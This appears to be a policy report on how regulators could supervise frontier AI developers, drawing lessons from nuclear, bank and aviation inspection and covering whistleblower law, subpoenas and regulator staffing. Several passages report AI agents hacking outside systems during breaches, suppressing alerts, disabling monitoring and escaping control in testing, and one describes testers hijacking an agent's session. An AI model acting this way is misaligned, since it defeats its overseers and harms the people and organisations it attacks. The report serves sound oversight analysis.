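The NRC says it now has about 150 resident inspectors. Two inspectors work at sites with one or two reactors, and three work at sites with three. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and ask plant employees whether anything worries them. When something goes wrong, they usually give the agency its first account of the event.

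Federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw, entitle nuclear plant inspectors to "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have passed the site's security and radiation checks. The owner must provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Plant employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The private evaluators at OpenAI have had much weaker rights.

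Resident inspectors at nuclear plants answer to managers outside the plant. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells regional managers to talk to their resident inspectors several times a week and to assess their objectivity every year. Residents must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and the agency discourages them from attending social events with plant staff.

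They also can't stay at one plant indefinitely. The limit was seven years until September 2025, when the commissioners raised it to ten because they were struggling to fill the posts, according to Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*. The agency's staff judged that its other safeguards would catch any loss of objectivity, and they may be right. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) had already found that inconsistent rules on the length of these postings could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

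It is hard to show how much safer the inspectors make nuclear plants. In 1980, plant owners liked having them but would not say that they improved safety. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. But inspectors check only small samples of a plant's work and can misread what they see.

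The worst known example is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the high-pressure water. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised how serious they were, so they did not fully pass them on to the officials who could have acted.

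Inspectors also need an agency that can support them. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for changes that, together with others, cut the hours of the standard inspection programme by 38% but kept two resident inspectors at each plant. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this by the plants' improved performance. Critics are more worried that the White House budget office can now review the agency's safety rules. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, told Nilsen that presidential orders had essentially broken the NRC's independence. Inspectors with full access to a plant are less useful if their superiors expect trouble for backing them.

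### Banks

The 2008 financial crisis surprised supervisors who had worked inside the largest American banks for years. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly from the New York Fed, and his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks. One interviewee said that capture set in within three weeks. Some supervisors avoided confrontation because they thought they needed a bank's cooperation to get information, although the law already entitled them to it.

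Beim found that supervisors were also too deferential to one another. Staff hesitated to disagree with their bosses, and the search for consensus slowed decisions and weakened findings. An examiner could therefore report a problem accurately and still have the warning dropped before it reached senior officials. Rotating examiners between banks would do little about this, since they would return to the same office culture.

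The Wells Fargo case shows that resident inspectors can receive warnings and still fail to act on them effectively. The bank's employees opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised, because managers set them very high sales targets. The OCC, which supervises national banks, had examiners resident at Wells Fargo. Its 2017 review of its own conduct found that by January 2010 they knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales incentives. The examiners raised these with the executive in charge, but the review found no evidence that they had made the bank investigate the cause. Regulators did not fine the bank over the accounts until September 2016.

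Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. The San Francisco Fed supervised the bank from about 70 km away. It had no supervisors stationed there, but from 2021 it had a team dedicated to the bank. Seven weeks after the failure, a review by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021 supervisors had found basic flaws in the bank's tests of whether it could survive a run, yet they still rated its access to cash as satisfactory. In 2022 they began work on a formal agreement to make the bank fix its management problems, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed.

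Barr found that the supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was as it tripled in size, and had not made it fix the problems they did see. Staff told his reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. Barr blamed this partly on policies from before his own appointment, so he was not a neutral judge. But the Government Accountability Office also concluded that the Federal Reserve had been too slow to escalate its concerns.

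These cases suggest that better access would not be enough. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors noticed many of the problems more than a year before the failure and understood some of them, and their agency had the power to act. They needed a point at which an unresolved finding would automatically lead to a penalty or restriction, so that examiners did not have to persuade colleagues to be tough.

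### Boeing's own employees

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it has long let some employees of manufacturers do checks on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these people itself and deal with them directly. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and managed them. Eventually about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

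Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, and none told the agency.

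The Boeing employees who inspected aircraft on the FAA's behalf had excellent access and knew the aircraft far better than most government engineers could, but Boeing paid them and decided their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the people Boeing chooses, managers may not interfere with their work, and these employees can talk directly to FAA advisers.

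In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, later told senators that the agency had been too hands-off, relying too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA put more inspectors on the factory floor and stopped Boeing from increasing production. An inspector watching the work might have seen that the bolts were missing, while an auditor would have had to notice that there was no record of the panel's removal.

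AI developers have no official role of this kind, but the White House accord looks uncomfortably similar to Boeing's system because it lets each company choose its own auditor. The auditors will at least work for outside firms, so their jobs will not depend on the developer in the same way.

### What makes an inspector useful

An inspector needs a legal right to enter, read documents and question staff. This matters most when relations are bad, because an inspector who relies on goodwill has a reason to be polite. Beim's findings also show that an agency has to make its staff use the right. If inspectors use it routinely, the company has no reason to treat a request as an accusation.

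Inspectors' pay, promotion and instructions should also come from outside the company, as they do for the NRC's resident inspectors but did not for Boeing's engineers. A separate employer does not prevent all leniency, as the evidence on state bank examiners showed, but it removes the most obvious threat to an honest inspector.

Rotating inspectors limits their friendships with company staff but sacrifices local knowledge. The NRC's use of pairs eases the problem, since the agency can replace one inspector while the other stays. Visits to other sites also help, because an inspector who has seen only one company may mistake its bad habits for normal practice.

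Inspectors should have quick access to someone with the power to act on their warnings. They do not need personal authority to shut down a reactor or stop a training run, and giving one person that authority could lead to expensive mistakes. A better rule would let them send urgent findings to a named official who had to respond in writing within a day or two. If the Wells Fargo examiners had worked under this rule, an official would have had to explain why 700 complaints required no further action.

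### Continuous supervision of AI developers

Some researchers, including Peter Wills in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), want governments to supervise AI developers the way they supervise the largest banks. Under this approach, called dedicated continuous supervision, a team of officials would work on a single company throughout the year, with wide rights to information and discretion over what to examine. Researchers at the New York Fed reported that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These supervisors spent most of their time reading daily, weekly and monthly reports, but they also met managers regularly and examined particular subjects in more depth.

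A government agency would employ the AI supervisors and charge the companies for them. The supervisors could ask for safety tests, internal incident records, transcripts of models' reasoning and alerts from monitoring systems. They could also try the versions of models that comply with any request, question staff and attend meetings. They would have much less need for details of the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. They would report confidentially to their agency. Wills would let the agency prohibit or delay a model's release, order changes to the model, or make the company withdraw it.

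An arrangement like this could have helped before the Hugging Face breach. A supervisor who read security alerts and talked freely to staff might have heard in late May that agents were reaching the internet, and kept asking about it until someone blocked the access. Supervision would probably not have revealed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had not noticed.

These officials may not need to be based at the company. British bank regulators mostly work from their own offices, and much of the evidence about an AI model consists of digital records. Nuclear inspectors have a stronger reason to be on site, because a leaking valve may not appear in a log. Still, some things about a company are easier to learn in person. A reasonable compromise would be to give inspectors a private office at each developer and the right to arrive unannounced, while they do most of their reading elsewhere. The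 NRC asks plant owners for about 250 square feet (23 square metres) of office space, which any frontier developer could provide.

Wills points out that supervision gives spies and hackers more people and systems to target. Examining model weights on the company's premises would reduce that risk because there would be no government copy to steal, but the agency would still need to vet its staff.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to tell whether supervisors are doing their job. The Beim report was not public until a commission investigating the financial crisis released it in 2011. An AI agency could publish the number of open findings at each company, how long each had been open and whether the company had missed a deadline, without describing any vulnerability. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings would have looked alarming in such a list. Publishing a bank's findings could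 start a run, but that objection is weaker for AI developers because they have no depositors.

Regulatory capture is the most serious objection. These officials would have wide discretion and spend years with a handful of rich, prestigious companies, any of which might offer them a much better salary. Wills suggests moving supervisors at least every five years, making them wait before they can work for a company they supervised, and having other officials review their judgments. With five developers and a five-year limit, someone could work for 25 years without returning to the same company. Job offers would be harder to deal with, because a long waiting period would put off the people the agency most wanted to hire.

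He also suggests examining the same issue at several companies at once. An agency could ask every developer in the same month what share of its agents' activity goes unmonitored. A company that had grown friendly with its own supervisors would then have to explain a poor answer to officials who had just heard better ones from other developers.

The cost would be modest for companies this large. If five developers each had 20 supervisors, at $400,000 a year per person including overheads, the total would be $40 million a year, four times the budget of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Each developer would pay $8 million, which is 1.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

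Finding the 100 people would be harder. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects governments to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. The NRC had this problem even with a much more established technology. It planned to have 49 inspectors at sites by September 1979 but had only 40, partly because Three Mile Island took up so much of its staff's time. Filling those posts took experienced people away from its regional offices. Inspectors may also be sent to sites that don't match their training. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes an inspector who had just done well in a course on one type of reactor when the agency sent them to a plant with another type.

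An AI agency could start smaller, with two residents at each developer and a shared group of specialists, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island. Ten good inspectors with clear legal rights would be a realistic start and would learn things that no quarterly summary contains. Governments should do this, provided the inspectors' superiors have the power to act on what they find and a duty to respond. Otherwise, a company could cite the inspectors' presence as evidence of safety even if nobody acted on their reports.

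### A body modelled on FINRA

The other main proposal would keep most of the staff outside government. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind, which the Treasury secretary had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

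Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved effective, they would have to take part to release a model in the United States.

| | Continuous supervision | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A government agency | A private organisation under federal supervision |
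| Funding | Compulsory fees on developers | The industry |
| What staff would see | Internal models, records, meetings and employees, all year | Models submitted up to 30 days before release |
| Whom they would tell | Their agency, in confidence | Unsettled, including how far to classify findings |
| Power to act | Stop, delay, change or reverse a release | Eventually, a condition of release in the United States |

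The FINRA-style body could pay more than the civil service, and one set of testers could compare every company's models in the same way. Submission thirty days before release is also much better than the release-day report that the state laws accept. But the body would do little about internal deployment, where the information gap is widest. The research model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so OpenAI would never have submitted it.

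FINRA's record suggests that limits like this matter. Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor regulated. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given the organisation credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Its staff did not pursue them properly, partly because they thought the certificates, issued by an offshore bank, fell outside their authority. An AI standards body with authority only over releases might respond the same way to a warning about an internal model.

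The Council on Foreign Relations raises a problem that FINRA has never had, which is that tests of frontier models will produce findings that are matters of national security. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If the government classified most of the findings, the body could turn into an offshoot of the intelligence agencies, and officials in California or Australia would learn little from it. If it avoided sensitive subjects to stay open, the most dangerous abilities might go untested.

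Access would also need a firm legal basis. A voluntary first phase would still let companies decide what outside testers may see, and the companies could judge whether the process had worked well enough to become compulsory. A law could avoid this by setting in advance the date when access becomes compulsory.

Industry funding is the most common objection, and critics often compare it to the funding of credit rating agencies, which gave high grades to bad mortgage securities while the banks issuing those securities paid the agencies. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests whether products are safe. Fire insurers funded it in its early years in the 1890s, and they lost money when products it had approved caused fires. The Council on Foreign Relations would instead have neutral funders pay for defining what counts as safe, and companies pay only for shared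 testing equipment.

Industry funding does not always weaken a regulator. Companies pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget and almost all of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's. The danger is greater when a company can switch regulators and take its fees with it. The Office of Thrift Supervision competed with other federal agencies to supervise lenders, and it was lenient with its largest customer, Washington Mutual, which supplied between 12% and 15% of its income. If five developers shared the cost of an AI standards body equally, each would supply 20%. Congress could remove most of that leverage by setting the fee in law and not letting developers choose their regulator.

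## How do regulators learn what a company will not volunteer?

No American or European regulator has inspectors inside a frontier developer. Officials who suspect that a company is withholding information can hope that an employee speaks up, or they can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Employees can reveal problems that no official has thought of, but they may lose their jobs for doing so. A subpoena doesn't require an employee to take that risk, but officials need some idea of what to ask for.

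### Who can speak up, and to whom

Employees uncover a good deal of corporate wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they then lost their jobs, quit under pressure or were given very different duties.

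Laws that protect whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing from inside an organisation) differ in whom they cover and what those people may report.

| | California, SB 53 | California, general labour law | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants, shareholders | Current and former employees, contractors |
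| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any law or regulation | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to deal with a serious public danger |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases | Federal agencies, Congress or the employer |
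| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Lapses on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it |

SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. Under SB 53, large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, update them monthly on the company's response, and pass the concerns to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

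These protections are strong but cover few people. Suppose an engineer on the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May had wanted to tell California's attorney general. SB 53 would not have protected an engineer whose job was to improve the models and had nothing to do with safety. The general labour law would have, but only if the engineer reasonably believed that someone had broken a law, and a badly contained experiment may be legal. Even a safety specialist would have needed reasonable grounds to fear a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion to be protected by SB 53.

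SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures also leaves out foreign governments. Somebody at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach 29 days before Services Australia did, and the law would not have protected an employee who reported it to the Australian government.

European law covers more people. The AI Office also opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could use the channel, but probably could not rely on a European court to win back a job in California. The report would also have to be about a breach of the AI Act, whose duties mostly apply to models on the European market.

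A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would fill the biggest gap by covering staff in any role and letting them report a serious danger even if no law was broken.

None of these laws pays whistleblowers, though money seems to help. In American health care, people who expose fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Adding similar rewards to SB 53 would achieve little, because its maximum fine is $1 million. The SEC pays whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties it collects, and at that rate an SB 53 whistleblower would receive at most $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

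### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what the three had described in an open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The leaders denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the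 three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies.

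Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing its evidence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* documents that all three had publicly criticised the industry before. Wang had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development, and Korbak had posted that he was glad to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI had tolerated this, which counts a little in its favour. But if Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, his former colleagues have no way to know which conversations with an evaluator could lose them their jobs.

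The effect on the people who stayed may matter more to regulators than the dispute. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC (2026). SB 53 would still protect a frightened employee who wrote to the attorney general, but that employee may not want to rely on it.

SB 53 would probably not protect someone fired for talking to METR, because private evaluators are not on its list of recipients. The federal law on trade secrets has the same limit, since it shields people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Korbak's claim that OpenAI punished him for raising concerns internally fits SB 53 better, if those concerns were about a catastrophic danger.

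### California's case against OpenAI

Alabama used its legal powers sooner than California did after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's consumer protection law. Alabama's capital is more than 3,000 km from OpenAI's headquarters, so distance does little to stop an official from demanding documents.

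California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more leverage than most of his counterparts elsewhere because he had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, summarising a Politico report). In early September he announced a formal investigation into the breach. On 30 September he served a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement.

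Much of California's case against OpenAI relies on what the company had already published, including its August account of the Hugging Face breach. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

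The most important new fact is that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reports that the complaint counts 27 published incidents.

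The gap between 27 and 80 may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI could have published several related incidents as one case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) also notes that the company reported the cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Still, an official who had read everything OpenAI published would have badly underestimated how often the company lost control of its agents.

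The other claims are still allegations. California says that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. It also says that OpenAI stonewalled the investigation, answering the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms.

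OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Sworn evidence could clarify how OpenAI discovered that it had lost control. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's published account, one of its own security alerts started the investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The two versions may be compatible, but a regulator judging OpenAI's monitoring would want to know whether staff noticed the alert or the announcement first. Internal logs and testimony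 could settle that.

California brought its claims under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. It wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, but it could count far more violations. When California sued Johnson & Johnson under the same competition law for misleading people about pelvic mesh implants, the judge counted each misleading brochure and sales message as a separate violation. An appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million in 2022, almost six years after the state sued.

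An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could be more useful than any fine, but if it took six years, it would apply to models that nobody has designed yet.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began looking at AI developers before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. It sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, 85 days after the disclosure, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In each demand, which ran to more than 50 pages, the agency asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over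 AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

The FTC can act against misleading claims and against unfair practices that substantially injure consumers. The two breaches don't fit easily under the unfairness authority, because the Hugging Face breach harmed another company and the Medicare breach affected a foreign government. It therefore makes sense for the FTC to request marketing materials, since a developer that advertised careful testing it did not do may have deceived its customers even if its agents never touched their data.

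How far the FTC goes will depend partly on politics. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has aligned it with President Trump's priorities, and Trump prefers enforcing existing laws to writing new rules for AI. The FTC also sent OpenAI a 20-page letter in 2023 asking about its security practices, and apparently brought no charges.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry covers the evaluator METR as well as the two developers. If the FTC demanded METR's files, it might obtain findings that developers had redacted from public reports. That would be a useful shortcut for the agency, but developers might then show evaluators less.

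A 2006 US law lets the FTC share confidential evidence with foreign agencies investigating similar conduct, so Australian consumer officials, for example, could legally obtain some of what it collects. The FTC would have to agree, and the foreign agency would have to know enough to request the evidence.

### How late a legal demand arrives

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how long it can take regulators to get the truth from a company that wants to mislead them. From the 2009 model year, the company fitted American diesels with software that reduced pollution only when it detected an official test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements of emissions far above the legal limits. California's Air Resources Board questioned the company for more than a year and received a series of technical excuses. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors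 and told a California regulator that the cars behaved differently on the road. The company admitted the cheating two weeks later, while regulators were refusing to approve its models for the next year.

Outside tests made California suspicious of Volkswagen's diesel emissions, and an employee explained the results. California's threat to withhold approval of new cars put pressure on the company to talk. AI regulators have no such outside test for models used only inside a company, and developers don't need California's approval to use or release a model.

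In the Hugging Face case, even the quickest subpoena came about three months after OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet. Before 21 July no attorney general had a reason to ask. An employee could have reported the agents' behaviour in May, but would first have had to realise it was dangerous and find a legal protection that covered the report. Neither a subpoena nor an employee could have revealed the Medicare breach before OpenAI found it.

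Subpoenas work better once officials suspect one problem and want to know about others. California began with a single breach and learned that there had been more than 80 incidents, even though OpenAI's answers were thin. The state may learn much more now that it has sued, since it can demand documents and question witnesses under court supervision. But if Bonta is right that OpenAI refused to give details of the other incidents, his office learned little about most of them in the 47 days between serving its subpoena and suing.

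Pusateri's complaint about unfair treatment also deserves an answer. OpenAI published more about its failures than the law required, and California quoted its disclosures against it in court. A rival that published nothing would have given Bonta far less to quote, so other companies now have a reason to disclose less. Questioning every developer at once, as Wills suggests, would weaken that incentive, and the FTC has begun to do this with OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials could ask each company to list every occasion in the past year when an agent used a system without authorisation, whether or not anyone had suspected a breach.

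## Can governments understand what they are told?

Even when a developer honestly lists every time an agent used a system without authorisation, officials need the skill to pick out the dangerous entries. They need the same skill to read test results. Suppose a developer reports that its model tried ten times to break into a practice network and failed every time. A model that succeeds in 3% of attempts would fail ten times in a row about 74% of the time, but over 100 attempts it would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. The report would be accurate, but an official who had never run such a test might not ask why the developer stopped at ten.

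Lack of expertise can stall a regulator that has already noticed a problem. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw signs of corrosion but did not recognise how serious they were. Even with OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, Services Australia needed four days and specialist help to confirm the weakness. An agency in this position can ask the company what its report means, but then it relies on the company for both the facts and their interpretation.

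### Who works for the regulators

| Body | People | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | None; it tests models that developers share |
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | Less than a third of the British institute's staff | None; its testing agreements are voluntary |
| EU AI Office | 125 to 140, about 70 of them in the two units that enforce the AI Act | Can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine their providers |
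| New York's new office | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Keeps the register and can require more reporting |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A disaster agency that also receives AI reports | Can refer suspected violations to the attorney general |

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of government computing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

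The Associated Press puts the annual budget of the American CAISI, which the government has since renamed CAISSI, at $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year government loan, for a total of $15 million. The British institute has almost six times that larger figure. CAISI's staff are few but highly regarded, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

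The EU's AI Office has a larger staff, but only a minority work in its safety unit. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models, days before the Office gained its enforcement powers. If 40 people were split equally among five developers, each company would get eight, about half the team that the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest American banks.

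The two enforcement units had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the European Commission (2026) expects to offer about 40 more contract posts in 2027. Only one of the four job profiles is for technology specialists; the others are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Recruiting has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in March 2026 that two hiring rounds in 2025 had produced 27 technology specialists, for an office with well over 100 responsibilities.

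The state offices are at the greatest disadvantage. New York could expand its office quickly, because developers pay for it. California sends AI reports to an agency that mainly prepares for fires, floods and earthquakes, and SB 53 sets no qualifications for the officials who review them. Arnold and Llerena expect that governments will need more staff to process what they receive, and will probably have to rely on outside auditors too.

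Pay explains part of the shortage. The British institute has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000 a year (about $190,000), more than half of it a special allowance on top of civil service pay. Federal rules capped most American civil servants' salaries at $195,200 in 2025. That December, OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on the dangerous abilities of AI models. This was a senior post, but few governments can pay close to that much even for their own senior posts. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs take jobs in the private sector.

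In May 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire more of the researchers who live there. The EU has had a diplomatic office in the city since 2022, but its AI inspectors work for a department in Brussels. The studies of bank supervisors suggest that being nearby should help, but those examiners could demand to see a bank's loan files, while British staff in San Francisco have no right to enter a developer's building. For now the office probably helps mainly by letting researchers join the British government without leaving California.

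### What the testers have found

In September 2025, OpenAI described what the British and American institutes had found in its systems. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but CAISI's staff got round those protections. Their method worked about half the time and would let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

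Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI gave it versions of the models without some of the usual restrictions and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company chose what to include. But the ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence that government experts can add something. OpenAI had the facts but misjudged them, and an official who only read its assessment would have repeated the mistake.

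CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often removed safeguards so that testers could see what a model was capable of. Even so, Transformer found that the reports published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Those reports are an imperfect measure of CAISI's work, since it can do some of its testing in classified settings, but the contrast is consistent with the difference in the two bodies' budgets.

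Britain has the better testers but no power to make a developer act on what they find. In its September letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The institute's knowledge does not always spread well within the British state either. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested with the institute.

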